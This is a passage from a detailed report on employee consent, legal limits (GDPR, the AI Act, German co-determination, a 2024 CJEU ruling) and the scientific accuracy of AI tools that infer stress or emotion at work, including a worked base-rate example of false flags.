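The European Commission has made the position less clear. In a footnote on emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, it says that these systems will also require consent under data-protection law, but it does not explain there how an employer could get valid consent from people the regulators consider unable to refuse.

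Even when consent is valid, an employer must collect only what it needs, and the statutory bans on inferring emotions still apply.

### The Amellio study

Regulators mostly reason from the general relationship between employers and employees. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues asked 15 people what would stop them from making a real choice. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and three American universities, recruited the participants in August 2022 through mailing lists and personal contacts. The participants came from ten organisations and included software developers, designers, researchers and a former union organiser. They met online in six focus groups of about 90 minutes, though last-minute rescheduling left one group with a single member.

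The researchers first asked participants for their general views on consent, then introduced five criteria that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, uses to explain sexual consent. By these criteria, meaningful consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The GDPR has close equivalents for all of these except enthusiasm.

Next, participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data in the background from a work device and a wearable sensor and gives users insights into their wellbeing. Using Amellio is voluntary, but managers encourage it. The researchers kept the description vague to draw out a range of reactions. Finally, they showed participants sketches of three possible improvements: a clearer and more detailed consent screen, a meeting where an employee could question their manager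 and one of Amellio's developers, and a government policy on employees' health data.

The researchers sorted the obstacles that participants described into four layers. The deepest is the employer's power. Employers own the work devices and the data on them, put profit before wellbeing and control employees' income. In the United States, they often also provide health insurance. One participant feared that an employer might use the data to decide on health benefits, and would worry less at a non-profit that offered few benefits.

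Employees may not know their rights, and their employer's power may make them afraid to negotiate. An autistic participant would not explain their concerns about Amellio to a manager because that might reveal their autism. The former union organiser pointed out that nothing obliges a manager to answer questions truthfully, and that the American labour board is slow to act when employers break the law. Several participants said that employers simply expect employees to agree. One assumed that Amazon's warehouse workers had consented on paper to wearing a wristband, but that anyone who refused would not have the job.

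Data that looks harmless can reveal something sensitive once there is enough of it, and a camera may film colleagues who never agreed to it. Participants who build AI systems were among the most sceptical that Amellio could work at all, and one thought it impossible to infer emotions from faces.

The last problem with consent is poor design. Apps usually ask for consent once, at the start, and make the agreement hard to find again. They also tend to make people share all their data or none. Even the improved consent screen asked people to tick boxes before explaining how Amellio would analyse their data.

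Participants suggested many remedies, including changes to the technology and the workplace. Developers could publish evidence that the technology works, provide a clear "no" button, ask for each type of data only when a feature needs it, and periodically remind users to review their choices. Employers could promise not to penalise refusal, give people time to think, let several employees question the manager together, and accept supervision by an outside body. One participant suggested that American workers could consent more freely if their healthcare did not depend on their employer. Another would rather have $500 to spend on health technology or a gym, without telling the employer which.

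Some of these proposals conflict. More detailed choices mean more questions, and participants recalled that people had learned to click through website cookie notices without reading them. They also disagreed about whether a kind employer could solve the problem. The former head of a charity could imagine using Amellio responsibly with volunteers, but the participant who wanted the $500 replied that a kind employer has no need to control the system. Two people saw no need for enthusiasm, since they often hand over data reluctantly in return for something useful. They seem right, because people can freely accept a trade they don't love, and employees may show enthusiasm only because their manager is watching.

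Participants also disagreed about when an invitation becomes pressure. Several thought the proposed meeting with a manager would feel like another attempt to make them agree. Others considered it coercive only if the employer singled people out, and one software developer thought it would be fine if every employee received the same offer. Asking everyone removes the fear that the manager has already noticed something wrong, but it doesn't help the one person in a team of ten who says no after the other nine have said yes. Another participant therefore wanted managers not to know who had signed up, since this knowledge can change what a team regards as normal.

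A study this small can reveal obstacles that a designer or regulator might miss, but not how many employees face them. The participants were all white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. They would probably find it easier than a warehouse worker would to refuse an employer, so the study may understate the pressure to consent. But the researchers looked for people with experience of privacy and unequal power, who may be unusually suspicious. No participant had to refuse a real manager, and the researchers did not test whether any of the remedies would make consent freer.

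### Newer research on consent at work

Later work supports the concern that employees have difficulty refusing their employers, though it does not measure how common this is. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), employed creative workers said they had little power to stop a company from training AI on what they produced. One said that staff could not really tell the company not to use their code. These interviews were about ownership of work rather than wellbeing.

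*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who argued that coercion and consent can exist together because even a harsh workplace needs its workers to cooperate. Negotiations and daily routines gradually align what employees want with what the company wants. After years in a firm that treats constant measurement as normal, an employee might therefore sincerely agree to a tool that measures stress. Asking employees whether they felt pressured would not detect this influence. Taken to its limit, however, the argument would cast doubt on nearly every choice people make at work, including whether to join a union. It is more useful as a reason to examine how employers present the choice than as proof that employees have no real choice.

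Employees can't make a choice about a tool they don't know exists. *AI-Driven Feedback Systems, Digital Labour, and Silent Quitting* (2026), which is about African workplaces, warns that workers may not know that software uses their communication patterns and survey comments to measure engagement. It calls for strong consent procedures, but a consent form for "the annual survey" would not be enough if employees didn't know what the software did with their answers.

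### Ways to say no

Employers can build an option to refuse into a monitoring tool in several ways. The table compares six of them by how well they protect an employee who would rather not take part.

| Mechanism | Can managers see a refusal? | Does refusing cost anything? | Can the employee change their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by default | Only if they can see who has joined | Not if everyone gets the same support | Yes, by joining later |
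| Choice by data stream | Perhaps, from missing data | The results may be less accurate | Yes, for new data |
| Pausing | Yes, if the system records pauses | Perhaps an awkward explanation | Yes, immediately |
| Off-duty shut-off | No, because it applies to everyone | No | There is no individual choice to change |
| Withdrawal with deletion | Yes, if they used to receive the scores | It must not, under the GDPR | Yes, but the old data are gone |
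| Administration by a third party | Not if the provider keeps the list private | Not if the employer can't reward joining | Yes, if the provider makes it easy |

Under an opt-in system, a tool collects nothing until the employee switches it on. This protects people who are too busy or too nervous to switch it off, and one Amellio participant specifically asked for it. With Cisco's burnout detection, by contrast, an administrator switches it on and chooses which agents it covers. Opting in can still become a formality if a manager uses a team meeting to read out the names of employees who haven't joined.

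**Choice by data stream** lets an employee share, say, a calendar but not a webcam. The messaging app Signal similarly asks for access to the camera only when someone wants to use it. Amellio participants liked the idea, but those who build AI systems doubted that it was practical. A model that learned from calendars, typing and heart rate together may perform badly without one of them, perhaps in ways nobody can predict. One participant pointed out that users can't see how they slept without supplying their sleep data. An employee who withholds some data should at least learn how much less reliable the score becomes.

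Pausing the analysis suits short private moments. The Article 29 Working Party recommends this option for company vehicles that employees may also use privately, so that a driver can turn off location tracking during a visit to the doctor. An employee might similarly pause a stress-monitoring tool after bad news from home. But a manager may notice the gap in the record and ask about it, and the answer may reveal more than the tool would have. The system could avoid this by recording a pause in the same way as a lunch break or a lost connection.

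An **off-duty shut-off** needs no decision by the employee. The Working Party thinks employers are unlikely to have any legal basis for tracking employees' vehicles outside working hours. To guard against theft, it suggests recording the location only if the vehicle leaves a wide area, such as the region. Stress and fatigue tools are harder to limit because some depend on sleep data. A shut-off at six in the evening would make a sleep tracker useless, so an employer would have to do without the tracker or ask for consent to a much greater intrusion. A shut-off also doesn't help someone who objects to monitoring during the working day.

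**Withdrawal with deletion** comes closest to undoing a decision. When someone withdraws consent, the employer must generally delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Amellio participants also wanted the right to have everything erased when they left the company. But deletion can't make a manager forget a score, and the score's influence is hard to remove from a model already trained on it. Withdrawing may also be more conspicuous than never joining, because a manager who has seen an employee's results every week will wonder why they stopped.

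**Administration by a third party** is the most direct way to keep the employer from seeing who refuses. An occupational health provider could invite the employees, keep the list of participants and hold the data. The employer would pay a fixed fee, because an invoice that charged per named user would reveal who joined. The provider still works for the employer and wants to keep the contract, so employees would need an enforceable promise of secrecy. This arrangement still wouldn't satisfy the Working Party if the tool tracked health through a wearable and the employer received the overall trends.

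A combination of mechanisms would work better than any single one. Employees could opt in through an outside provider, the tool could stop recording after work, and anyone could leave without their manager finding out. Even then, the former union organiser's objection to Amellio would remain. An employer that controls the laptop may be able to see an employee click on the invitation, and the employee can't know whether the employer is watching.

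### Tools whose results only the employee sees

An employer can avoid much of the pressure by never receiving the results. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an organisation that offers all its staff, as a gift, a fitness tracker that records steps, heartbeat and sleep. Only the employee should have access to the health data. Dealings between the employee and the manufacturer are a matter for them, but the employer should check the manufacturer's privacy policy before choosing the device.

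The AI Act's ban makes no mention of private results, but the European Commission allows something similar for training. It says a call centre may use emotion recognition for employees' personal training if:

- nobody responsible for HR receives the results;
- the results can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion;
- the tool has no other effect on the working relationship;
- the employer is not using training as a way round the ban.

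So an agent could practise difficult calls with software that reports when they sound impatient. If the trainer mentioned the results to the agent's team leader, the allowance would no longer apply. In this example, the Commission relies on keeping the results from anyone who could use them against the agent, and doesn't mention consent. It is easier to check who received the results than whether the agent felt free to refuse.

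It's less certain that the same reasoning covers a private stress monitor. The Commission's example concerns training, and the Commission says elsewhere in its guidelines that systems for detecting burnout at work remain prohibited. An employer could argue that the ban aims to prevent abuse of power and that a score only the employee sees gives the employer no power. But Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for private results, and a court need not follow the Commission even on training. An employee who buys a watch and checks it during a break is in a safer position, because the Act's duties for users of AI do not apply to personal, non-professional use.

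A promise is not enough to make a tool private, so the software could calculate the score on the employee's own device, send nothing to a server and provide no report for administrators. Cisco's feature, by contrast, sends its report to supervisors. The Amellio study also shows how hard it is to gain people's trust. The researchers described an app that gave its insights to the user, yet participants still asked who else could see the data and what their manager stood to gain. One worried that using the app would leave traces, even if the feedback itself stayed private.

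Voluntary disclosure can also erode privacy. Suppose an employee with low stress scores shows them to a manager to support a request for a promotion, and others follow. Soon the manager may assume that people who don't share their scores have something to hide. To prevent this, the employer would have to refuse to consider scores that employees volunteer. The Commission's conditions lead to the same conclusion, since volunteered scores can affect a promotion as much as those an employer collects.

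A private score can show employees that they are overloaded, but it can't reduce their workload. Anyone who needs fewer calls must still ask for them. Some people prefer this because they can decide when to raise the subject and don't have to mention the score.

### When employees decide together

One remedy from the Amellio groups was for employees to meet the manager together. German law takes this idea further by giving works councils the right to block monitoring technology. A council can demand evidence that a stress tool works or insist on an opt-in. Its members are also less exposed than a lone employee who turns down a manager's request.

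The works council's co-determination right comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that Germany's Federal Labour Court applies it to any device suitable for monitoring, so an employer can't avoid the council by promising not to look at the data. For public-sector staff, the Federal Administrative Court reads a nearly identical rule more narrowly. According to GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates*, that court asks whether the technology creates actual "monitoring pressure". A stress dashboard with individual scores would probably meet either test, but an ordinary calendar program might meet only the Labour Court's.

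The council's powers vary with the AI tool. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) advises employers to examine each system's features and intended use, but to expect at least the council's general right to information and its rights under section 87 to apply. Noerr describes the council's right over monitoring technology as defensive. On that view, a council can use the right to resist or reshape the employer's plan, but not to make the employer buy a stress tool that the staff want.

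Employers and unions judge works councils' power over workplace software very differently. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct software on principle and exercise their rights just for the sake of it. The metalworkers' union IG Metall advises councils to rule out the monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start, because employees who fear that a helpful system is watching them will use it quite differently. Both positions are compatible with the same law, and what a council achieves depends a good deal on who is elected. Most American employees face the choice alone because they have neither a works council nor a union to negotiate for them.

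### The Court of Justice on workplace agreements

An agreement between an employer and a works council doesn't settle whether monitoring is lawful. The EU's Court of Justice made this clear in *MK v K GmbH* on 19 December 2024. K GmbH, a German company, already had a program for managing staff data when its corporate group decided in 2017 to introduce Workday, which stores data in the cloud. The company's agreement with its works council for a test phase listed the data it could transfer, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers, and prohibited it from using Workday to appraise staff during the test.

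The company transferred more than that to its parent's server in the United States. According to the law firm Heuking (2025), the extra data included salaries, home addresses, marital status and tax numbers. One employee, the chair of the works council, sued for €3,000. A regional court dismissed the claim because it did not regard the alleged loss of control over the data as damage that deserved compensation. The case then went to the Federal Labour Court, which asked the Court of Justice how far works agreements may depart from the GDPR.

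Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to set more specific rules for employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements. The Court of Justice held that such agreements must still respect the GDPR's general principles, its list of legal bases and its limits on sensitive data. National courts must be able to review fully whether an agreement meets these requirements, including whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any clause that falls short. The judges accepted that employers and works councils know their workplace well, but warned that they must not agree to weaken employees' protection for economic or practical reasons.

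CMS's *European Court of Justice* notes that German labour courts had previously allowed the parties some flexibility, but the parties no longer have it. If a works council accepted a stress dashboard in return for two extra days of holiday, a court would disregard the holiday when deciding whether the dashboard was necessary.

The Federal Labour Court decided the original case on 8 May 2025. It found that the data processing had not been necessary, according to CMS's German-language commentary *EuGH*. heise online's *Too much data in the cloud* reports that the employee received €200 plus interest. Few people would litigate for years for that sum, so the right to a full review will matter most when a union or a regulator takes up a case.

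*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) takes a more trusting view of collective bargaining. It argues that unions represent the people AI systems govern, and that government agencies should respect the terms unions negotiate instead of overriding them with their own guidelines. This is a good reason not to let an agency weaken a deal that protects workers, but it is less persuasive when the deal exposes some of those workers to monitoring they reject.

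### What can a majority decide for a dissenter?

Suppose 80 of 100 employees want a stress dashboard and the works council approves it in a collective agreement. Consent under the GDPR is personal, so the council can't consent for the other 20, but the agreement may make their consent unnecessary. The GDPR allows employers to use health data where this is necessary for duties under employment law and a collective agreement authorises it with suitable safeguards. The dashboard could then include the dissenters against their will, though they would have the right to ask a court whether it was necessary.

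A majority of employees has more freedom to add protection than to remove it. The European Commission says that collective agreements more favourable to workers than the AI Act may be allowed or even encouraged. An agreement could therefore forbid a stress tool that the Act permits, but even a unanimous vote would not legalise one that the Act prohibits.

A moral argument supports the same asymmetry. If the council rejects the dashboard, the 80 who wanted it lose a service they can partly replace with their own watches or a conversation with a doctor. Imposing it would make the 20 who object lose control over information they had kept private, and they may never fully regain that control. So where refusal endangers nobody else, it seems fair for a majority to veto a tool or set conditions for its use, but not to enrol people who object. A works agreement could apply this principle by making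 the dashboard voluntary and barring managers from seeing who joined. The GDPR's introductory paragraphs mention collective agreements that set the conditions for employees' consent.

Some data include both people who agree to the analysis and people who refuse it. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a microphone in a meeting room picks up everyone. If one employee lets the software analyse their chats, it will also process the words of a colleague who said no. The software could discard the colleague's half of the conversation, though this would make the analysis somewhat less accurate. If it can't, employees can't each decide for themselves, and somebody has to decide for everyone involved. A works council is better placed to do so than the employer, but a person who objects to the microphone should at least be able to hold the meeting somewhere else.

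## Can the tools tell who is stressed or vulnerable?

A works council that demands proof of a stress tool's accuracy may be told that it is "85% accurate". This means the tool's output matched a particular set of labels, for a particular group of people, 85% of the time. Whether it can identify stressed employees at another company depends on where those labels came from and who those people were.

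### What counts as a correct answer

Stress has no agreed unit or instrument, so researchers have to choose a proxy. In studies of daily life, they usually ask people how stressed they feel. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 such studies and found that most collected their labels through short surveys on participants' phones. People can report feelings that no sensor records, but they use rating scales differently, and an employee who suspects the boss will see the answers may play down the strain.

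*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Wearable Sensors*, a 2026 review, describes self-reports of stress as useful but noisy. It rates cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, as more objective if researchers measure it in saliva during a standard laboratory test. However, cortisol also rises after waking and during hard exercise, so it shows how the body is reacting but not whether someone finds the job too much.

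Observers miss stress that people hide, so labels based on observers' ratings, self-reports and physiological measures can differ. A receptionist might report severe stress while looking calm and having a normal cortisol level.

Researchers also have to decide which scores count as stress. One study that Sharma and colleagues reviewed counted the top three points of a five-point scale as high stress, and another set the cutoff at 50 on a scale of 100. Several teams instead compared each answer with that person's own average. By that standard, an employee who has been overwhelmed for months has about as many "unstressed" days as a relaxed colleague. A model trained this way learns to recognise when someone is more stressed than usual, so a good result is weak evidence that it can tell an employer which staff are under strain.

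### Faces

Much face-reading software assumes that people scowl when they are angry and smile when they are happy. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, compared that assumption with decades of research, including an analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes (11% to 35%, depending on the emotion), so software that relies on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

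It would also raise false alarms, but it is hard to say how many because most of the studies did not report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, for example when they scowl in concentration. Smiles are also an unreliable sign of emotion. In a field study of 119 winning judo fighters, only 25 gave the kind of smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and they tended to do so when interacting with an audience. Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements carry information, but not reliably or specifically enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them.

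Later research has refined this conclusion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

The most favourable evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). Alan Cowen, the lead author, works at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, then tried to predict from viewers' faces what each video had made people feel on average. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.26 with one American viewer's face and 0.14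 with one Japanese viewer's face, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80 when the team averaged the faces of many people who had watched the same video.

So faces reveal something about feelings, but an employer who films one employee has to rely on the weaker relationship. Averaging over a team may not help, because colleagues at their desks are not all reacting to the same thing. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, which few people do during desk work.

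In *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (2022), Kaur, McDuff and colleagues tested face-reading software on people doing their normal jobs. Fifteen employees of a technology company let the software analyse their faces for a day and kept a diary of their feelings in half-hour intervals. The software labelled most faces "neutral" nearly all day. When the researchers ignored that label and took the strongest remaining emotion, the software's reading matched the diary on whether a feeling was positive, negative or neutral only 35.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three options.

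The researchers' best match was 58.6%, which they reached by looking for sudden changes in expression and adding data on typing, mouse use and distance from the screen. Part of the gain came from a rule that counted a negative or neutral face as positive if the person was working intensely. They devised the rule after talking to these 15 people and tested it on the same people, so it would probably do worse on other people.

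In interviews, employees explained some of the mistakes. One short employee sat far back and looked up at the screen, which made them look angry. Another said that the software recorded every yawn as surprise, and a third suspected that it had recorded sideways glances at passing colleagues as contempt.

### Wearables in the laboratory and in daily life

Wearables appear to detect stress well in the laboratory. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) fitted 35 students with several devices, including an ordinary Garmin sports watch. The students rested for ten minutes, then counted backwards in sevens, heard sudden loud noises and put their hands in ice water. The researchers trained a model on all but one of the students, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every student.

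The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher stress score to a random moment of stress than to a random moment of rest. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With data from the Garmin, the median student's result was 0.961 for mental arithmetic, but only 0.73 when the noises and ice water also counted as stress. For a quarter of the students, the second figure was 0.51 or lower. Adding skin conductance from laboratory equipment raised the median to 0.984, but that requires electrodes wired to a machine.

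Even the 0.73 comes from comparing a stressful task with sitting still. On an ordinary working day, people also climb stairs, drink coffee and laugh with colleagues, all of which can raise the pulse.

Leiden University's press summary *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) describes a study in which Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues compared smartwatch readings with people's own reports. In the study, 800 young adults wore a Garmin watch and reported their stress and tiredness four times a day. The watch's stress score had no meaningful correlation with the stress they reported, and in a quarter of cases it pointed in the opposite direction. The watches were much better at measuring sleep. The University of Marburg's *New publication about EMA* explains that the device can't tell whether someone is stressed or pleasantly excited.

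*Assessing stress level scores against wearables* (2025) also casts doubt on the Garmin watch's stress score. The score improved predictions of how stressed people felt only marginally, and heart rate alone was more strongly related to how stressed they felt.

Researchers who build their own models from wearable data report results ranging from barely above chance to perfect. Much of that range may come from how they test the models. If the same person's data appear in both the training and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the person. For example, if Ana has a fast pulse and reports high stress most days, the model can learn to label her pulse "stressed" without learning anything that applies to other people. Sharma and colleagues found that 13 of the 28 studies where this mattered had not clearly ruled it out. One of the 13 reported 100% accuracy for ten people, and another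 reported 85% for information workers.

Larger studies of employees tend to report more modest results. A model for 1,002 staff in technology, banking and the public sector chose correctly among three stress levels 42% of the time. A study of 74 office workers, which did keep training and test data properly apart, reported 51% accuracy. *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables* (Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues, 2022) found that models of information workers' stress did better than versions trained on shuffled stress scores, so the data contained a real signal. But the effects were small to moderate, with a correlation of 0.25 between predicted and reported stress, according to the review's summary of the study.

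All the reviewed studies appeared before May 2024, so they did not use today's strongest AI models. A better model could extract more from the same data, but it could not distinguish stress from excitement if a watch recorded both as the same change in pulse. It also could not determine which label is correct.

### Computers, calendars and messages

*Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers* (Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the most relevant evidence on whether office software, which needs no wearable, can detect stress. The study followed 46 remote employees of a large technology company for four weeks. Software logged their email, calendar, application, keyboard and mouse activity, and used the webcam to track facial movements and estimate pulse and breathing. About once an hour it asked them how stressed they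 had been in the last half hour, which produced 4,747 answers. The researchers divided each person's answers as evenly as possible into high and low stress.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of stressed moments a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The model scored 78% when data from the same people appeared in both training and testing. It scored 46% on people whose data was not used in training, slightly below the 48% from random guessing. When an employer first installs such a product, the model has not been trained on data from any of the employees.

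Personal data raised the score considerably, to 68% after 15 working days of data from the person and 74% after another week. But those data included the person's own stress reports, so an employer would have to ask each employee about their stress every hour for three weeks to train software meant to detect it without asking. Cisco's burnout models are also personalized, but outsiders can't tell whether this improves them in the same way without knowing how Cisco labelled its training data.

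Questions about the previous night's sleep were the most useful single source of data, scoring 72%. Facial movements scored 68%, email counts 58% and calendars 48%, the same as guessing. Keyboard activity had a correlation of 0.05 with stress, compared with 0.55 for employees' own ratings of the demands on them. An employer worried about overload would therefore learn far more by asking employees about their workload than by monitoring their typing.

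Morshed and colleagues counted emails but did not read them, so we can infer little from their results about how well large language models detect distress in messages. Only one of the 34 studies in the review by Sharma and colleagues used large language models, and it gave them wearable readings and some context about the user. That study covered 16 people and did not compare the models with a simpler one, so its reported average error of 0.32 is hard to judge.

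Messages have the same problem with labels, since a model's output may match other readers' judgements and still be wrong about the writer. "Fine, I'll do it tonight" could come from someone close to collapse or someone who likes working in the evening, and employees who want to seem capable choose their words to give that impression. A convincing test would compare the model's output with what writers privately reported at the time, using writers whose messages the model had not seen. Current language models may well be better than sensors at recognising distress that people put into words, but many strained employees never mention their distress in writing.

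### Burnout, phishing and resignation

Studies of longer-term stress are more relevant to burnout than hourly readings are. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 168 office workers who wore wristbands. A model predicted whether their scores on a stress questionnaire would rise or fall, and was right 69.1% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, but the model predicted changes in stress and did not diagnose burnout. According to *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection*, developers commonly use a questionnaire cut-off to divide people into high and low stress, then test their models on the same people who supplied the training data.

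*Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, an October 2026 feasibility study, includes Garmin's daily stress level among its inputs, along with sleep, steps and variation in the time between heartbeats. If that stress level barely tracks how stressed people feel, it is a weak basis for a burnout model. The sleep data may be more useful.

Predictions about phishing and resignation should be easier to check, because the outcomes are recordable events. A vendor could score every employee in January and compare the scores in December with records of who had clicked on a simulated phishing email or resigned. The scores would have to stay hidden until then, because managers who saw them might change the result. For example, an employee marked as likely to leave might get worse assignments and then resign, which would make the prediction look right.

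The vendor should also have to show that its product predicts phishing clicks or resignations better than simple alternatives do. Clicks could be predicted from whether the person clicked last time, and resignations from pay and length of service. Evidence that a product recognises stress does not show that it predicts either outcome better, since many relaxed people click on bad links and many people resign because they have found a better job.

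### Who gets more of the wrong scores?

The clearest measured difference between groups is cultural. Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones. Its output had a correlation of 0.01 with what Japanese viewers felt, compared with 0.80 for a model trained in Japan. The main reason was that viewers in North America and Europe showed amusement, disgust and joy over 60% more strongly than those in Japan. Adjusting for this raised the American model's correlation to 0.67. There were only 61 Japanese participants, so the exact figures may not hold for Japan as a whole. Still, a vendor that tested its product only in the United States would not know how well it works in Japan.

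The team also checked the labels on its recordings for racial bias and found none. This is reassuring about that one research dataset, but the check did not measure the error rates of commercial tools.

Sex can also affect the readings. The software that Kaur and colleagues tested detected some sadness in all the women for at least 90% of the day, but not in most of the men. The researchers interpreted this as a real difference in how women and men express emotion. Whatever the reason, a tool that ignored this difference would flag more women as sad while they were just working. *Assessing stress level scores against wearables* also found that sex influenced physical reactions to mental stress.

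Disabled and neurodivergent employees have the most reason to worry about these tools, but the evidence about them is the thinnest. Barrett and colleagues found at best weak evidence that people who have been blind from birth make the expected facial expressions when they feel emotions. The review of wearables covered only healthy people and excluded studies of people with a diagnosed mental disorder or chronic condition. An employer therefore can't use its figures to estimate how often a tool would be wrong about someone with depression, or someone taking beta blockers, which slow the heart. An autistic employee who avoids looking at the camera or speaks in an even tone might also get misleading scores, though the size and direction of the error would depend on the tool. Only one of the 34 studies tried to reduce bias between demographic groups.

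### One flag in a firm of 1,000

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are severely strained. It buys a tool that flags 80% of the strained employees (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of the others (its specificity). The tool would flag 80 employees who are severely strained and 180 who are not.

The tool flags 80 of the 100 strained employees and misses 20. It also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. That makes 260 flags, of which 80 are right:

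80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

A manager who sees one flag and knows nothing else should therefore think that the employee is probably not severely strained. The flag raises the chance from 10% to 31%, which is useful but doesn't establish that the employee is strained. An employee without a flag has a 2.7% chance of being strained, since 20 of the 740 people the tool did not flag were strained.

The result changes with the accuracy of the tool and the choice of threshold:

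| Sensitivity | Specificity | Employees flagged | Strained employees missed | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 364 | 33 | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 260 | 20 | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| 95% | 95% | 140 | 5 | 68% |
| 99% | 99% | 108 | 1 | 92% |

The sports watch's median AUROC across all three laboratory tasks was 0.73. That would allow roughly the results in the first row, if the scores of strained and unstrained people follow similar bell curves. Because the AUROC comes from laboratory tasks, 80% is a generous assumption for daily life. The stricter threshold in the third row does not flag most of the unstrained employees, but half of the strained ones get no help.

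Repeated scoring makes an employee more likely to be falsely flagged at some point. If the tool's errors were independent from week to week, an unstrained employee would have a 59% chance of at least one false flag within four weeks. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same people, such as an employee who always looks angry while working at a screen. Fewer people are then falsely flagged, but the effect on those people is worse, because a manager may take the fourth false flag as confirmation of the first three.

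An average can also hide a group for which the tool works badly. Suppose 40 of the 900 unstrained employees have a condition that lowers the tool's specificity for them to 40%. The tool would wrongly flag 24 of them instead of 8, but its overall specificity would fall only from 80% to about 78%. A vendor could honestly report that figure without noticing the problem.

How the manager should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Offering a flagged employee a short break does little harm to the 180 who don't need one. Taking a project away from all 260 would penalise more than twice as many unstrained people as strained ones. An occupational nurse could talk to everyone with a flag and find most of the 80, but the firm would have to pay for 260 conversations and would still miss the 20 strained employees who weren't flagged. It could instead send all 1,000 employees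 a short confidential questionnaire and offer the nurse to anyone who wanted to talk.

### If the tools became accurate

If a vendor matched the last row of the table and could show that the result held for every group of employees, managers could generally trust a flag. That would greatly weaken the objection that the tools label calm people as angry or unstable, as well as the doubts about the science that EU legislators gave as a reason for their ban. An employer could also answer the Hungarian regulator's point about inaccuracy in the Budapest Bank case.

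The objections based on privacy and on employers' power would remain, and accurate scores would be more tempting to use for promotions and redundancies.

If a tool is judged by whether it matches what employees would say about themselves, even a perfect one gives them only information they already have. It mainly lets someone else find out without asking them. The tool is more useful to employees if it detects a decline before they do, or predicts an illness they can still avoid. Fatigue detectors have that advantage, but developers would have to demonstrate it for tools that measure office stress.

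A single large study could settle much of the factual dispute. Researchers would recruit staff from several employers and countries, including disabled and neurodivergent people, and the vendor would finalize its model before seeing any of their data. For six months, participants would report their stress to the researchers, never to their employer. Clinicians who had not seen the tool's scores would interview them, and the researchers would later check who had gone on sick leave. The study would need around 250 strained employees to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, which means 2,500 participants if one in ten is strained. Researchers would have to recruit more people to get reliable figures for smaller groups.

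The researchers should also give everyone a short questionnaire about workload and sleep, and compare its results with the tool's. If the questionnaire identified as many of the people who later became ill as the tool did, employers would have little reason to collect the more intrusive data.

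## Do group-level results protect individuals?

Some vendors answer objections to individual stress scores by giving employers only group results. A hospital manager who sees that stress averages 7.8 out of 10 on the night shift and 4.1 on the day shift learns something about working nights, but apparently nothing about any one nurse. The remedy, such as an extra member of staff, would also apply to the whole shift.

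*Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2023) reports discussions with 33 people from 12 organisations about uses of group-level results. A third helped to govern their organisation, a third built AI systems, and the rest were employees whom a tool might analyse. A privacy specialist thought HR could look for a "pathology in the organization" and fix it for everyone. A salesperson suggested that a manager whose whole team worked overtime could use the figures to ask for an extra team member.

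But the software usually has to collect data on each employee, and score each one, before it can calculate an average. A well-documented example is Microsoft's Viva Insights, which analyses working patterns. It measures meetings, emails, chats and calls rather than stress, but the same problem would arise with a stress dashboard. NHS Education for Scotland's *Viva Insights privacy notice* tells staff that managers get only "aggregated, anonymous data" about their teams, but according to the same notice, the software processes employees' data for a rolling 27 months.

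Besides managers, analysts at the employer also use the software, and they can produce tables with one row per employee and a code in place of the name. The code gives little protection if the row also shows that the person is the only senior engineer in Leeds. Jake_Caddes (2023), a Microsoft employee, explains in the forum post *Viva Insights Privacy Policies* that analysts' results can also include names or staff numbers if the employer has uploaded them.

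### Minimum group sizes

The usual safeguard is a minimum group size, below which the tool shows no result. Employers that use Viva Insights must set this minimum to at least five, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*. A manager with four staff would therefore see no group result for them.

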